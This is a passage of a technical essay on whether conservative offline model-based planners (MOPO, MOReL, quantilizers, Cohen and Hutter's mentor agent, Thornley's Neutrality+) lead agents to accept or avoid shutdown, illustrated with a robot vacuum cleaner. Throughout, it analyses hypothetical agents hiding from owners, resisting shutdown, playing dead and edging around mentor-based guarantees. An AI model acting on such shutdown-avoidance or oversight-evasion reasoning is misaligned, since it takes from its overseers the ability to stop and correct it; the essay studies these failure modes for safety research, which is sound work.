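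Still, a coefficient suited to errors in movement could be far too small for errors about shutdown. If engineers applied λ = 5 directly to the hazard error of 0.0065, the penalty would take only 0.03 off each step's reward. The best-looking spot, at 0.8 per step, would then score 57 instead of 59, and the cleaner would still leave the hall. λ would have to be about 50 to cancel the error exactly.

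### Plans that really work

Suppose all five models correctly predict that nobody can switch off the cleaner while it is under the bed. A penalty based on model disagreement or prediction error is then zero, so the trip still scores 82.

Yu and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the policy that MOPO ends up choosing:

J(chosen policy) ≥ J(π) − 2λ · ε(π), for every policy π.

Here ε(π) is the discounted total of the error estimates u along π's imagined runs. If π is the trip under the bed and the models predict it perfectly with no uncertainty, ε(π) is zero, and the theorem guarantees that the chosen policy is worth at least 82. Staying put is worth only 50, so the agent has to go under the bed or do something at least as good. The theory that protects the agent from spurious plans therefore also commits it to plans that really work.

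Averaging several models has an effect similar to that of better data. When one of the 1,000 plans really halved the hazard, the planner chose it about 24% of the time using a single model. With five models whose errors were independent, it would choose that plan about 99% of the time.

A penalty can still deter a real plan while part of the route is unfamiliar. Suppose the cleaner must cross five unfamiliar steps to reach a familiar place where nobody can switch it off. On the way, it earns 1 per step and faces the usual hazard. Removing the hazard adds 49.7 points to its value on arrival, which is worth 45 at the start after adjusting for discounting and the hazard. The same adjustment makes the five penalized steps count as 4.8. The penalty per step must therefore exceed 45/4.8, or about 9.4 times the reward per step, to deter the cleaner from going.

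| Unfamiliar steps | Penalty per step needed | Error estimate u needed if λ = 99 | Error estimate u needed if λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8 | 0.49 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 0.09 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

With the theoretical coefficient, an error estimate of about 0.09 at each of the five steps would deter the cleaner. With a coefficient of 5, the estimate would have to be 1.9, but a total variation error can't exceed 1. MOPO's predicted spread has no such limit, so it could be large enough in principle.

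The penalty works much better if the destination is also unfamiliar. The cleaner would then be penalized at every step it stayed there, and about 0.47 per step would be enough to keep it away. The hardest plans to deter pass briefly through unfamiliar territory and end in familiar territory. Yu and colleagues consider allowing such plans a potential advantage of their method, MOPO, over MOReL. A policy trained with MOPO can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground, while MOReL ends an imagined run once uncertainty passes a threshold.

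Engineers could set the penalty high enough to stop the five-step plan, but it would also affect every other plan. At 9.4 points per step, the agent would reject any route with five unfamiliar steps that gained less than 45 points, including useful new ways to clean the house. If the cleaner crossed those five steps by accident, training on the recording would make them more familiar and reduce the penalty.

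### Good scores without a penalty

Recent results raise doubts about whether good performance requires an uncertainty penalty. NEUBAY, an algorithm by Ni and colleagues, trains without one on imagined runs, each using a model picked at random from a set of 100. Its policy has a memory, so it can learn to infer from experience which model best fits its environment.

A choice between two levers illustrates the effect of an uncertainty penalty. The recordings show only the first lever, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large penalty always pulls the first lever, even if the second is much better. An agent without a penalty tries the second lever for a while and keeps using it if it pays more. The agent without a penalty might also try an unfamiliar hiding place to see whether hiding there kept it running longer.

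On 12 standard datasets of simulated walking and running, NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. The best conservative method averaged 83.6. NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets tested. On maze tasks, it scored 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best competing method that used a model.

Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY. They scaled it so that a coefficient of 1 subtracts 1 from the reward when the models disagree by their average amount on the recorded data:

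| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The last two rows leave out tasks with scores close to zero. The comparison somewhat favours the first column, because the other settings were tuned without a penalty. The penalty helped a great deal on some datasets. With the best coefficient, the score on one hopping dataset rose from 54 to 106. But the best coefficient varied from task to task, and the settings were chosen by testing policies in the true environment. Using the same method to tune a penalty against shutdown avoidance would mean letting the agent try to avoid shutdown and seeing how often it succeeded.

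These results don't show whether a penalty removes spurious shutdown-delaying plans, because no agent in these tasks has to learn when people will switch it off. NEUBAY's formal set-up assumes the rule for when a run ends is known, and its imagined runs use the true rule. Ni and colleagues adopted this practice from MOPO and similar methods so that they could compare results fairly. The running robot's task has no such rule, the hopping and walking tasks have one, and in the mazes a run ends when the agent reaches the goal. A method could therefore score well on all of these tasks and still make large errors about shutdown.

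### Overestimates that don't come from the model

A planner can overrate a plan even if its world model is perfect. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving everything else the same. With no model error, MOPO-style penalties become zero, and the agent did much worse on most tasks. The score of a leading penalty method fell from 115 to 8 on one walking dataset and from 113 to 6 on a hopping dataset. Scores on the running tasks changed much less.

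The cause was that the imagined runs were short. If a run lasts five steps, some states may be reachable only on the fifth. The agent uses its value estimate for such a state to evaluate the previous step, but it never takes an action from that state, so nothing corrects the estimate. The policy then moves toward the states with the highest estimates, and the error spreads to the values of other states. The imagined rewards stayed below 10, but they would have had to be around 100 million for model errors to explain the values that Sims and colleagues saw.

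In a simple test environment, correcting the values of 0.4% of states solved the problem. For harder tasks, training several value networks and using the lowest estimate brought the score on the walking dataset back to 104 with the true dynamics. The paper concludes that existing penalties worked mostly by accident, because the states that are hard to reach in a short imagined run tend to be far from the recorded data, where uncertainty about the dynamics is also high.

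This matters for shutdown because a short-sighted planner's estimate of its future comes mostly from Q. Suppose the cleaner's imagined runs reach the bedroom only on their last step. Even if its world model correctly predicts that the owner's app works there, no imagined run lasts long enough to include a shutdown in the bedroom. Q's value for the bedroom could be 100 or any other number, and a penalty on model uncertainty would not correct it. Engineers who saw the cleaner heading there might wrongly blame the world model.

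Longer imagined runs reduce this problem because they rely less on the value estimate. In the running example, Q supplies 94% of a plan's value after three imagined steps, 28% after 64 and almost none after 512. The longer runs in NEUBAY's training typically lasted between 64 and 512 steps. Ni and colleagues stopped each run when the models disagreed by more than a set limit. When they tightened the limit so runs stopped much sooner, the average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, with severe overestimation. But longer runs also make the planner rely more on the model's predicted endings, so an error in a learned shutdown prediction would matter more.

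### Correcting the model with preferences

Engineers could ask people to correct uncertain predictions instead of steering the planner away from them. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy proposed this in *RENEW* (July 2026). They show a person two imagined runs, ask which is more realistic, and adjust the model to make the preferred run more likely. They ask mostly about runs that start where an ensemble of models disagrees. The question has to be about realism because someone asked which run does the task better might choose the one that takes a shortcut through a wall.

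They tested the method on small mazes with 1,600 preference labels. These are the shares of moves that the model predicted correctly:

| Maze size | Before | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

A program, not people, produced the labels by comparing each imagined run with the true outcome. People would make mistakes and would notice some errors more easily than others. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured the repaired models' accuracy, but not whether a planner stopped exploiting them. Preferences are an inefficient way to learn a model from scratch, since it took about a million labels to match a model trained on 1,000 recorded moves.

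People could probably correct some spurious shutdown-delaying plans in this way. The cleaner's owner knows that the phone app works in the bedroom and could reject an imagined run in which it doesn't. But RENEW might never request feedback about the bedroom, because all the models agree that it is safe. Even if it did, small hazard errors would be hard to spot. Over ten steps, a hazard of 1% per step leads to a shutdown about 10% of the time and a hazard of 0.35% about 3% of the time, so most runs would contain no shutdown in either case.

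Honest answers about which runs are more realistic would also show the planner plans that work. The cleaner's model wrongly predicts that its owner can reach behind the sofa, so the planner underrates going there. If the owner correctly labels the run in which the cleaner stays switched on behind the sofa as more realistic, the planner gains another way to avoid shutdown.

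## Does conservative planning make an agent accept shutdown or avoid it?

Conservative planning can make an agent accept shutdown or avoid it, depending mainly on how the agent's data represents shutdown. A conservative planner favours outcomes and behaviour that the data covers well, or assumes the worst about everything else. If the data contains many shutdowns, the planner treats shutdown as a familiar outcome with a value of 0. If the data stops just before shutdown, the planner has no information about what comes next and may rate shutdown as the worst possible outcome.

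### A halting state for unfamiliar steps

MOPO's penalty lowers the reward for an uncertain step but lets the imagined run continue. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, proposed a stricter method for learning from a fixed set of recordings:

1. Four networks learn to predict the next state.
2. A detector compares their predictions for each combination of state and action. If any two networks differ by more than a set threshold, the step counts as unfamiliar.
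3. In the planner's version of the model, every unfamiliar step leads to an extra state called HALT. The agent can never leave it and gets a reward of −κ there at every step.
4. The planner looks for the best policy in this altered model.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls MOReL the canonical method of this type. MOReL had the best score on 12 of 20 datasets from tasks with simulated walking robots. The same kind of planner without the halting state also learned well at first, but on three of the four robots its performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of training. Kidambi and colleagues took this as a sign that the planner was exploiting the model.

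They also proved that if κ equals the largest possible reward, a policy's value in the altered model can exceed its true value by at most 2γα · r_max/(1 − γ)², where α is the largest total variation error on any familiar step. This ignores errors about where runs start. In the running example, the bound is 19,800α. If a hazard error of 0.0065 passed as familiar, the bound would allow an overestimate of 129 points, although the actual overestimate is 24. The detector makes a yes-or-no decision, so an error below its threshold gets no penalty.

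MOReL rules out most hiding places that the robot vacuum cleaner has never visited, whether or not they would work. With κ = 1, the halting state is worth −100, so an unfamiliar step that earns 1 scores 1 − 99 = −98. But the planner can still choose to go under the bed if the cleaner has often cleaned there. It can also still choose the bedroom, because the networks all wrongly predict that nobody can switch the cleaner off there.

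Shutdown itself can also lead to the halting state. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 1% chance per step that the owner reaches for the switch, but this is so rare in the data that the detector treats it as unfamiliar. The planner then expects −100 where it would otherwise expect 0, and the value of staying put satisfies

V = r + γ(1 − h)V − γh · κ/(1 − γ).

In the running example, V falls from 50 to about 0.5. It would still be 100 with no hazard, so the planner would give up to 99.5% of its reward at every step to remove the hazard, compared with 50% before. The familiar trip under the bed would score about 73, against 0.5 for staying put. MOReL therefore leaves the cleaner with fewer ways to avoid shutdown but can give it a much stronger incentive to use the rest.

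The size of κ matters too. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar method in which unfamiliar steps lead to a final state with a reward of 0. An unfamiliar step then has the same consequences as a shutdown that engineers logged as a termination. Suppose the owner's hand is already on the switch, which is a familiar situation, and the agent can escape only through an unfamiliar manoeuvre. With κ = 1, the manoeuvre scores −98 and accepting shutdown scores 1, the reward for the last step. If the final state is worth 0, both score 1, and the planner has no reason to prefer accepting shutdown.

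### The survival instinct

A conservative agent can learn to avoid early endings even if its reward gives it no reason to. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. Many agents trained on this data still did the task well, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward.

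Li and colleagues explain this with a theorem. By "survival" they mean staying within the data, not staying switched on. The main step is to show that a sufficiently conservative algorithm rarely leaves the data:

1. A conservative algorithm does nearly as well as possible on the reward in the data. It also does nearly as well as possible on other reward functions that match this one on the data and differ elsewhere.
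2. One of these other functions subtracts a large amount from the reward for every step outside the data.
3. A policy that often left the data would score badly on that function, so the algorithm can't have chosen it.

This requires that some policy can stay within the data in the long run. The theorem also shows that the agent will do well at the real task if the data has a "positive bias", meaning that any policy that stays within the data and nearly maximises the recorded reward also does well on the true reward. The remaining error shrinks as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more conservative.

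Li and colleagues proved that MOPO and MOReL both have this survival instinct. Their experiments used five algorithms without world models, so the instinct's strength in a planner is still unknown.

A small grid world containing a key and some lava illustrates the idea. The true reward is +1 for touching the key and −1 for touching lava. In the data, runs that touched lava stopped early, while the others continued until time ran out. An agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. The algorithm, PEVI, starts from pessimistic value estimates and lowers an action's value more the less often that action appears in the data. It therefore treats any run that was cut short as having the lowest possible return. When trained with zero, random or reversed rewards, PEVI learned to avoid the lava and go to the key, whereas an agent that copied the recorded actions failed.

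If the lava were instead a place where an operator switches the agent off, and each recording stopped at that moment, PEVI would learn to avoid the operator in the same way, even with a reward of zero everywhere. This is a problem for the no-gradient argument only if the agent's behaviour affected when its recorded runs ended. In the empty hall, shutdown was equally likely everywhere, so no action would keep the cleaner within the data longer than any other.

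The most striking results come from a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. These are the average numbers of steps before a run ended, up to a limit of 1,000, for ATAC, one of the two algorithms in the study with proven pessimism:

| Source of the data | In the data | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
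| Untrained policy | 22 | 79 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Partly trained policy | 457 | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Mixture of policies | 197 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |
| Partly trained and expert policies | 622 | 930 | 885 | 965 | 837 | 998 |
| Expert policy | 973 | 999 | 1,000 | 997 | 995 | 999 |

The true reward includes 1 point for each step that the robot stays upright. Reversing the reward should favour falling over immediately, yet the robot stayed up for almost the whole run on most of the datasets.

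However, in all the data with altered rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the steps in which the robot fell. They explain that a recorded fall adds a final state to the data, so the agent could stay within the data by falling. Deleting these steps makes falling unfamiliar, so a conservative agent avoids it. On the data from the untrained policy, deleting the falls while keeping the true reward raised the average from 79 steps to 567. Deleting them made little difference to ATAC on the other four datasets.

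The effect also depends on the algorithm and the data. Agents trained with two less conservative algorithms, IQL and CQL, lasted only 137 and 42 steps when given zero reward on the untrained policy's data. On a running task in which every recorded run had the same length, agents trained with altered rewards mostly did no better than the policy that produced the data.

### When staying within the data means avoiding shutdown

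The same instinct can also make an agent end its run. Li and colleagues tested agents on robot-arm tasks in which a successful run ended with a termination flag and a failed run timed out after 500 steps. With random or reversed rewards, a failed run earned more in total because it lasted longer. Even so, the two most conservative algorithms generally completed the tasks at least as often as an agent that copied the recorded actions. The termination flag marked success as a state where the agent could stay forever without leaving the data. A time-out gave no information about what came next, so a conservative agent had a reason to avoid it.

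Whether shutdown resembles the success or the time-out depends on the engineers. In the running example, a MOReL-style planner with κ = 1 could give it very different values:

| How the data represents shutdown | Approximate value of shutdown |
|---|---|
| As a termination, with many examples | 0 |
| As a termination, in a situation too rare to be familiar | −100 |
| As a truncation, in a state that also occurs in the middle of runs | 100, as if the run continued |
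| As a truncation, in a state that occurs only at the end of recordings | −100 |

A planner that stays within its data will therefore avoid shutdown if what follows shutdown is missing from the data, or too rare to count as familiar, and the data contains a familiar way to avoid it. For example, if the cleaner has often been under the bed, it can go there to avoid shutdown without taking an unfamiliar step. If the only way to stay on were to break its own switch, which no recording shows, staying within the data would rule that out.

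Engineers could remove the first condition by recording many shutdowns as terminations. That would only raise the value of shutdown back to 0, so a planner with positive rewards would still give up half its reward to remove the hazard. Engineers could also try to remove the second condition by deleting every recording in which the cleaner avoided shutdown. In a similar experiment on a set of safety tasks, Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step and ran ordinary conservative algorithms on the remaining data. These algorithms did about as well as the best specialised methods, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle.

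But MOReL's detector checks one step at a time, so it would accept a new plan made up of familiar steps. Kidambi and colleagues intended this, because MOReL improves on the recorded behaviour by combining familiar steps in new ways.

Li and colleagues also warn that the bias in the data can work against what people want, and that engineers can't easily correct it by changing the rewards. If the longest recordings come from days when the cleaner happened to be hard to reach, a conservative agent may learn to be hard to reach, whatever the reward.

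### When the penalty exceeds the reward

A penalty for uncertainty can also make shutdown attractive. Suppose the cleaner's owners move to a new house, where everything is unfamiliar and the planner subtracts 1.2 from the reward of 1 at every step. Each step now counts as a loss of 0.2, and staying in operation is worth

V = −0.2 / 0.0199 ≈ −10.

Shutdown is worth 0 if the penalty stops when the run does. The planner would switch the cleaner off if it could, even though staying on is really worth 50. Removing the hazard would lower the value further, to −20, so the planner would now give up reward to make shutdown more likely.

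A penalty of 1.2 isn't extreme, since MOPO's theoretical coefficient of 99 produces it from an error estimate of about 0.012 per step. MOPO's guarantee still holds, because the penalised score is only a lower bound on what a plan is worth.

The cleaner may keep running after it enters unfamiliar territory if it can get back to a familiar place. Staying on there is worth 50 with no penalty, which can outweigh a series of small losses on the way. With the usual hazard, the cleaner would keep going if that place was no more than 89 steps away, and prefer shutdown if it was further.

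Martin and colleagues suggest using an agent's preference for shutdown under negative rewards as a "tripwire", a safeguard that stops an agent before it becomes dangerous. An agent designed to seek its own destruction would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of continuing to improve itself. Engineers wouldn't have to specify in advance which behaviour should trigger the tripwire. But Martin and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that it would be difficult to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

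An uncertainty penalty could act as a milder tripwire. The agent would work where its model was reliable and shut down where it wasn't, which might be what its engineers want. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) point out in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* that an agent that seeks shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of doing its job. If the cleaner can't reach its off switch, it may also have an incentive to annoy its owner until somebody turns it off.

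A planner that seeks shutdown can exploit its model's errors too. Gunter and colleagues describe an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. For example, the cleaner's model might misclassify standby mode as off, so the cleaner would go into standby and wake up later.

They proved that seeking shutdown is otherwise fairly stable. Suppose that in one environment, every policy within ε of the best reaches shutdown in fewer than N steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches shutdown in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it plays dead. The exception matters because even a tiny change to the environment can create a state in which the agent can play dead.

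### Shorter horizons

Engineers could make the agent care less about the future instead of changing how it treats uncertainty. At a discount factor of 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps, and most ways of avoiding shutdown stop being worthwhile:

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying put with a 1% hazard | 9.2 | 50 |
| Value with no hazard | 10 | 100 |
| Share of reward worth giving up to remove the hazard | 8% | 50% |
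| Share worth giving up for the safest-looking of 1,000 equally risky plans | 5% | 32% |
| Steps without reward worth spending to remove the hazard | 0 | 34 |
| Steps without reward worth spending to double the reward per step | 6 | 34 |

A shorter horizon weakens both real and spurious plans because it reduces what the planner would gain from a lower hazard. At γ = 0.9, the ten-step trip under the bed scores about 3, compared with 9.2 for staying put. This horizon is also below about 13 steps, the limit up to which a hazard error of 0.0065 can mislead the planner by no more than a point.

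The last row of the table shows the drawback of a lower γ. Suppose the cleaner could spend 20 steps emptying its dust bin and then earn twice as much reward per step. It would do this at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9. Lowering γ discourages useful investments as well as escapes from shutdown, since both give up reward now for more later. Engineers who want an agent to carry out long projects can't use a ten-step horizon unless they find another way to reward intermediate progress.

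A short horizon also does little to prevent last-minute resistance. If the owner is about to press the switch and the cleaner can prevent that by moving away, moving is worth about 8 steps of reward even at γ = 0.9. If hiding loses no reward, because the floor under the bed needs cleaning anyway, the planner still chooses to hide.

Gunter and colleagues mention heavy discounting as one reason an objective might encourage shutdown. In the running example, heavy discounting reduces how much the agent loses by accepting shutdown but never makes the agent prefer it, because the value of staying on remains positive at any discount factor.

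### Sampling from trusted behaviour

An agent can also stay close to the behaviour of somebody its designers trust. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer does this by choosing at random among good actions instead of always taking the best. Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives a summary. It works like this:

1. Start from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action if the trusted source were choosing.
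2. Rank the actions by how well the agent expects them to do.
3. Keep the best ones until together they make up a share q of the base distribution.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 0.1, the agent picks from the best tenth of what the trusted source might do, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under that source. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the agent's expected harm is therefore at most ten times the trusted source's, even if nobody specified that harm in advance. The post *when to use quantilization* explains that no other method achieves a higher expected score under a given limit on how much likelier any action may become. With q = 1, the agent purely imitates the trusted source.

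A quantilizer is less vulnerable than an ordinary planner to errors about shutdown. Suppose the base distribution gives equal probability to the 1,000 plans from the empty hall. The ordinary planner's choice among them seems to be worth 74. A 0.1-quantilizer picks one of the top 100 at random, and these seem to be worth about 61 on average. With 10,000 plans, that average stays nearly the same, while the ordinary planner's figure rises to 81.

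Quantilizing also makes an agent less likely to choose plans that really would help it avoid shutdown. If one of the 1,000 plans really halved the hazard, a maximizing planner with a perfect model would always choose it, but the quantilizer would choose it at most 1% of the time, however good its model was. Even that might be too often if avoiding shutdown once would be disastrous.

The bound depends on how often the trusted source takes an action, regardless of its reasons. Suppose the owner sends the cleaner under the bed on 5% of evenings because the floor there is dusty. A 0.1-quantilizer may then go there on up to half of all evenings, and those may be evenings when the owner wants to switch it off. The factor of ten also holds only if the agent chooses whole plans at once. If it quantilizes each step separately, the factor can reach 100 after two steps and 1,000 after three.

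### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that assumes the worst and sometimes asks a mentor to act for it. At each step:

1. The agent ranks its world models by how probable they are, given everything it has seen. It keeps the most probable ones until they cover a share β of its total belief, such as 95%.
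2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case value across these models.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and works out how well the mentor would do.
4. If the mentor's value is higher by more than a random margin, or if the agent's best worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

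In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero.

The main safety result is that the agent avoids causing events that have never happened before, provided β is high enough. Suppose there has never been a fire. One of the agent's world models matches reality until the first fire and predicts zero reward forever after. Nothing the agent has seen can count against this model, and a high enough β keeps it among those the agent considers, so an action that starts a fire has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers to the mentor. Nobody has to tell the agent what a fire is or that fires are bad, but it must not be too hard to compute whether one has started.

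The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w).

Here w is the agent's initial belief in the true world model, and c · w is its initial belief in the model that predicts zero reward after the event. If c · w is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires β of at least 0.99999, and β = 0.95 gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the agent's belief in the true model. They give no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

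It also follows that as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action the mentor would never take. But it may take the mentor's rarer actions much more often than the mentor does. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2. However high β is, in the long run the agent chooses the higher-reward action more than half the time.

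Suppose the trusted source sends the cleaner under the bed on one evening in 1,000 and has never sent it behind the sofa. The three methods that restrict the agent to familiar or trusted behaviour then offer different protection:

| Method | Going behind the sofa | Going under the bed |
|---|---|---|
| MOReL | Ruled out only if the networks disagree about it | No limit if it counts as familiar |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | Never happens | At most one evening in 100 |
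| Cohen and Hutter's agent | Almost never happens if β is close enough to 1 | No fixed limit |

A guarantee that an agent will never take certain actions is only as reliable as the base distribution. If engineers train a network to imitate the trusted source, the network will probably give a small probability to actions that the source would never take.

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee is also incomplete, because it covers only events that the agent itself completes. In the coin example, an observer would eventually become 99% sure that the choices weren't those of a fair coin, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice. The guarantee still holds, because the agent can bring such an event close and leave the last step to the mentor. Similarly, the cleaner might put itself where the mentor's next ordinary move takes it out of its owner's reach.

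Letting the owner switch the cleaner off can also be an unprecedented event. If this never happened while the mentor was in charge, the agent will consider a model in which it leads to zero reward forever, which is an accurate description of permanent shutdown. It will then prefer any familiar action with a better worst case, such as continuing to clean under the bed. A mentor could set a precedent by stopping whenever the owner reaches for the switch, as long as the owner later turns the cleaner back on. Permanent shutdown can't become a precedent this way. The proofs don't cover it either, because they assume the agent's real reward never falls to zero.

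## Would a planner that ignores its own lifespan still exploit such errors?

A planner that ignored its own lifespan would still exploit errors in its world model. But errors about the chance of shutdown would no longer affect its choices, because it would not favor a plan for seeming to delay shutdown.

### Preferences between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one complete run, and its length is the time until shutdown. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can choose between four runs:

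| Run | Length | Rooms cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 1 |
| B | 1 hour | 2 |
| C | 2 hours | 3 |
| D | 2 hours | 5 |

An ordinary agent would choose D. An agent that satisfies POST prefers B to A and D to C, but has no preference between a one-hour run and a two-hour run. Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random. This agent would therefore pick between B and D at random. It doesn't rate them as equally good, because then it would also prefer B to C, since it prefers D to C.

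An agent that picks run lengths at random might seem likely to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that in the real world no action guarantees a run of a certain length. An agent chooses between lotteries, each of which gives a probability to every possible run. In one of his examples, an agent that makes paperclips expects people to shut it down:

| Action | Run of 1 step | Run of 2 steps | Expected paperclips |
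|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. But resisting costs one paperclip however long the run turns out to be, and an agent with the property Thornley calls Neutrality never pays a cost like that to shift probability between run lengths. More exactly, it always chooses X over Y if:

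- X and Y give a positive probability to the same run lengths.
- For at least one of these lengths, it prefers what X leads to at that length.
- For every other length, X is at least as good by the agent's own preferences.

Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better in short runs and the other in long runs. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now or invest and earn $3 at the next step, with a 1% chance of shutdown in between. Thornley's stronger condition, Neutrality+, covers such cases. The agent chooses X over Y if

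Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given a run of length l, and the sum covers every possible length. Taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length under that option, but Neutrality+ leaves those probabilities out. Engineers can still make some lengths count for more by scaling the utilities at those lengths, as long as each length has the same weight for every option. The agent acts as if it were certain that it can't affect the chance of shutdown at any moment, although its beliefs about shutdown may be accurate.

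### Hazard errors in the running example

Suppose engineers scale the utilities so that the cleaner acts as if the hazard were 1% per step under every plan. A plan that earns r per step then scores r/0.0199, or about 50r, whatever the world model predicts about shutdown:

| Plan | True value | Ordinary planner's score | Neutral planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Best-looking of 1,000 unfamiliar spots, at 0.8 per step | 40 | 59 | 40 |
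| Trip to the bedroom | 41 | 82 | 41 |
| Trip under the bed | 82 | 82 | 41 |

The neutral planner rejects the real plan as well as the spurious ones. It uses none of the hazard predictions, so it doesn't have to detect which are wrong. The engineers' 1% figure doesn't have to be right either, because at any fixed hazard, ten steps without reward make both trips score less than staying put.

Thornley defines Neutrality+ for a finite set of run lengths, but a run in this example could last forever. He notes that the condition can cover infinitely many lengths if engineers choose the scales carefully. Here the weights shrink by 1% per step, so the sum stays finite.

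### What Thornley's proof assumes

The January 2026 version of Thornley's paper gets from POST to Neutrality+ in three stages:

1. POST covers preferences between runs, so the first stage extends it to lotteries. The agent must not prefer one lottery to another unless it prefers some possible run of the first to some possible run of the second. Its preferences must not form a loop. A third condition says roughly that if it has any preference between lotteries that share only some of their possible lengths, it must also have one in the clearest cases. The agent then has preferences only between lotteries with exactly the same possible lengths.
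2. An agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes must not pay to make some of them more likely. For example, somebody who doesn't mind which flavour of ice cream a spinning wheel picks has no reason to bribe the seller to bias it. Adding this condition gives Neutrality.
3. For each run length, the agent's preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility. Its choices between mixtures of short and long runs must put the utilities for different lengths on a common scale. Its preferences must be transitive, and swapping part of a lottery for an equally good part with the same chances of each length must make no difference to it. Together with Neutrality, these conditions give Neutrality+.

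Thornley adds two more conditions to conclude that the agent never resists shutdown. First, the agent must never choose an option when it prefers another available one. Second, for every way of resisting, there must be a way of allowing shutdown that is better at some run length and at least as good at the rest. He expects the second condition to hold nearly always, because resistance uses up time and energy that could have gone to the agent's goals.

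Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy most of the other conditions by default. That is plausible for a very capable agent, but a planner satisfies them only if its scoring rule does. Engineers who write the scoring rule themselves could use the Neutrality+ sum and wouldn't need the proof. The proof matters more if they train an agent on choices between runs of different lengths and hope that neutrality follows.

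### Errors about results

A neutral planner still picks the plan with the highest predicted score, so it tends to pick plans whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose the cleaner would earn 0.9 per step at each of the 1,000 unfamiliar spots, and the model's reward predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest prediction among these spots is then about 1.06 per step, for a predicted score of 53. The cleaner leaves the hall, where it would have scored 50, for a spot where it actually scores 45.

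The length of a run can also be evidence about what the agent can achieve. Thornley changes the paperclip example so that an agent that resists and survives takes its survival as a sign that it is powerful. It therefore expects 10 paperclips in the longer run instead of 2, which makes resisting the better option in that run, so Neutrality no longer rules it out. If both lengths count equally, Neutrality+ favours resisting by 10 to 4.

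Thornley thinks such cases will rarely cause trouble. Surviving after little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer to resist with very few resources, which would hardly ever work. In his example, the low-effort attempt raises the chance of a longer run from 10% to 10.01%. His reply depends on the agent drawing sensible conclusions from its survival, but a learned model could learn from a coincidence instead. If the cleaner's longest runs under the bed happened to fall on days when the floor was unusually dirty, the model might predict a high reward for hiding there and surviving.

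A planner could avoid this problem by imposing the run length instead of treating it as evidence. It would predict the rewards from each plan as if nobody would switch the cleaner off, then reduce their weight by a fixed 1% per step. The scores in the table above use this method. It matches Neutrality+ when run length carries no information about the rewards, but can differ from it otherwise.

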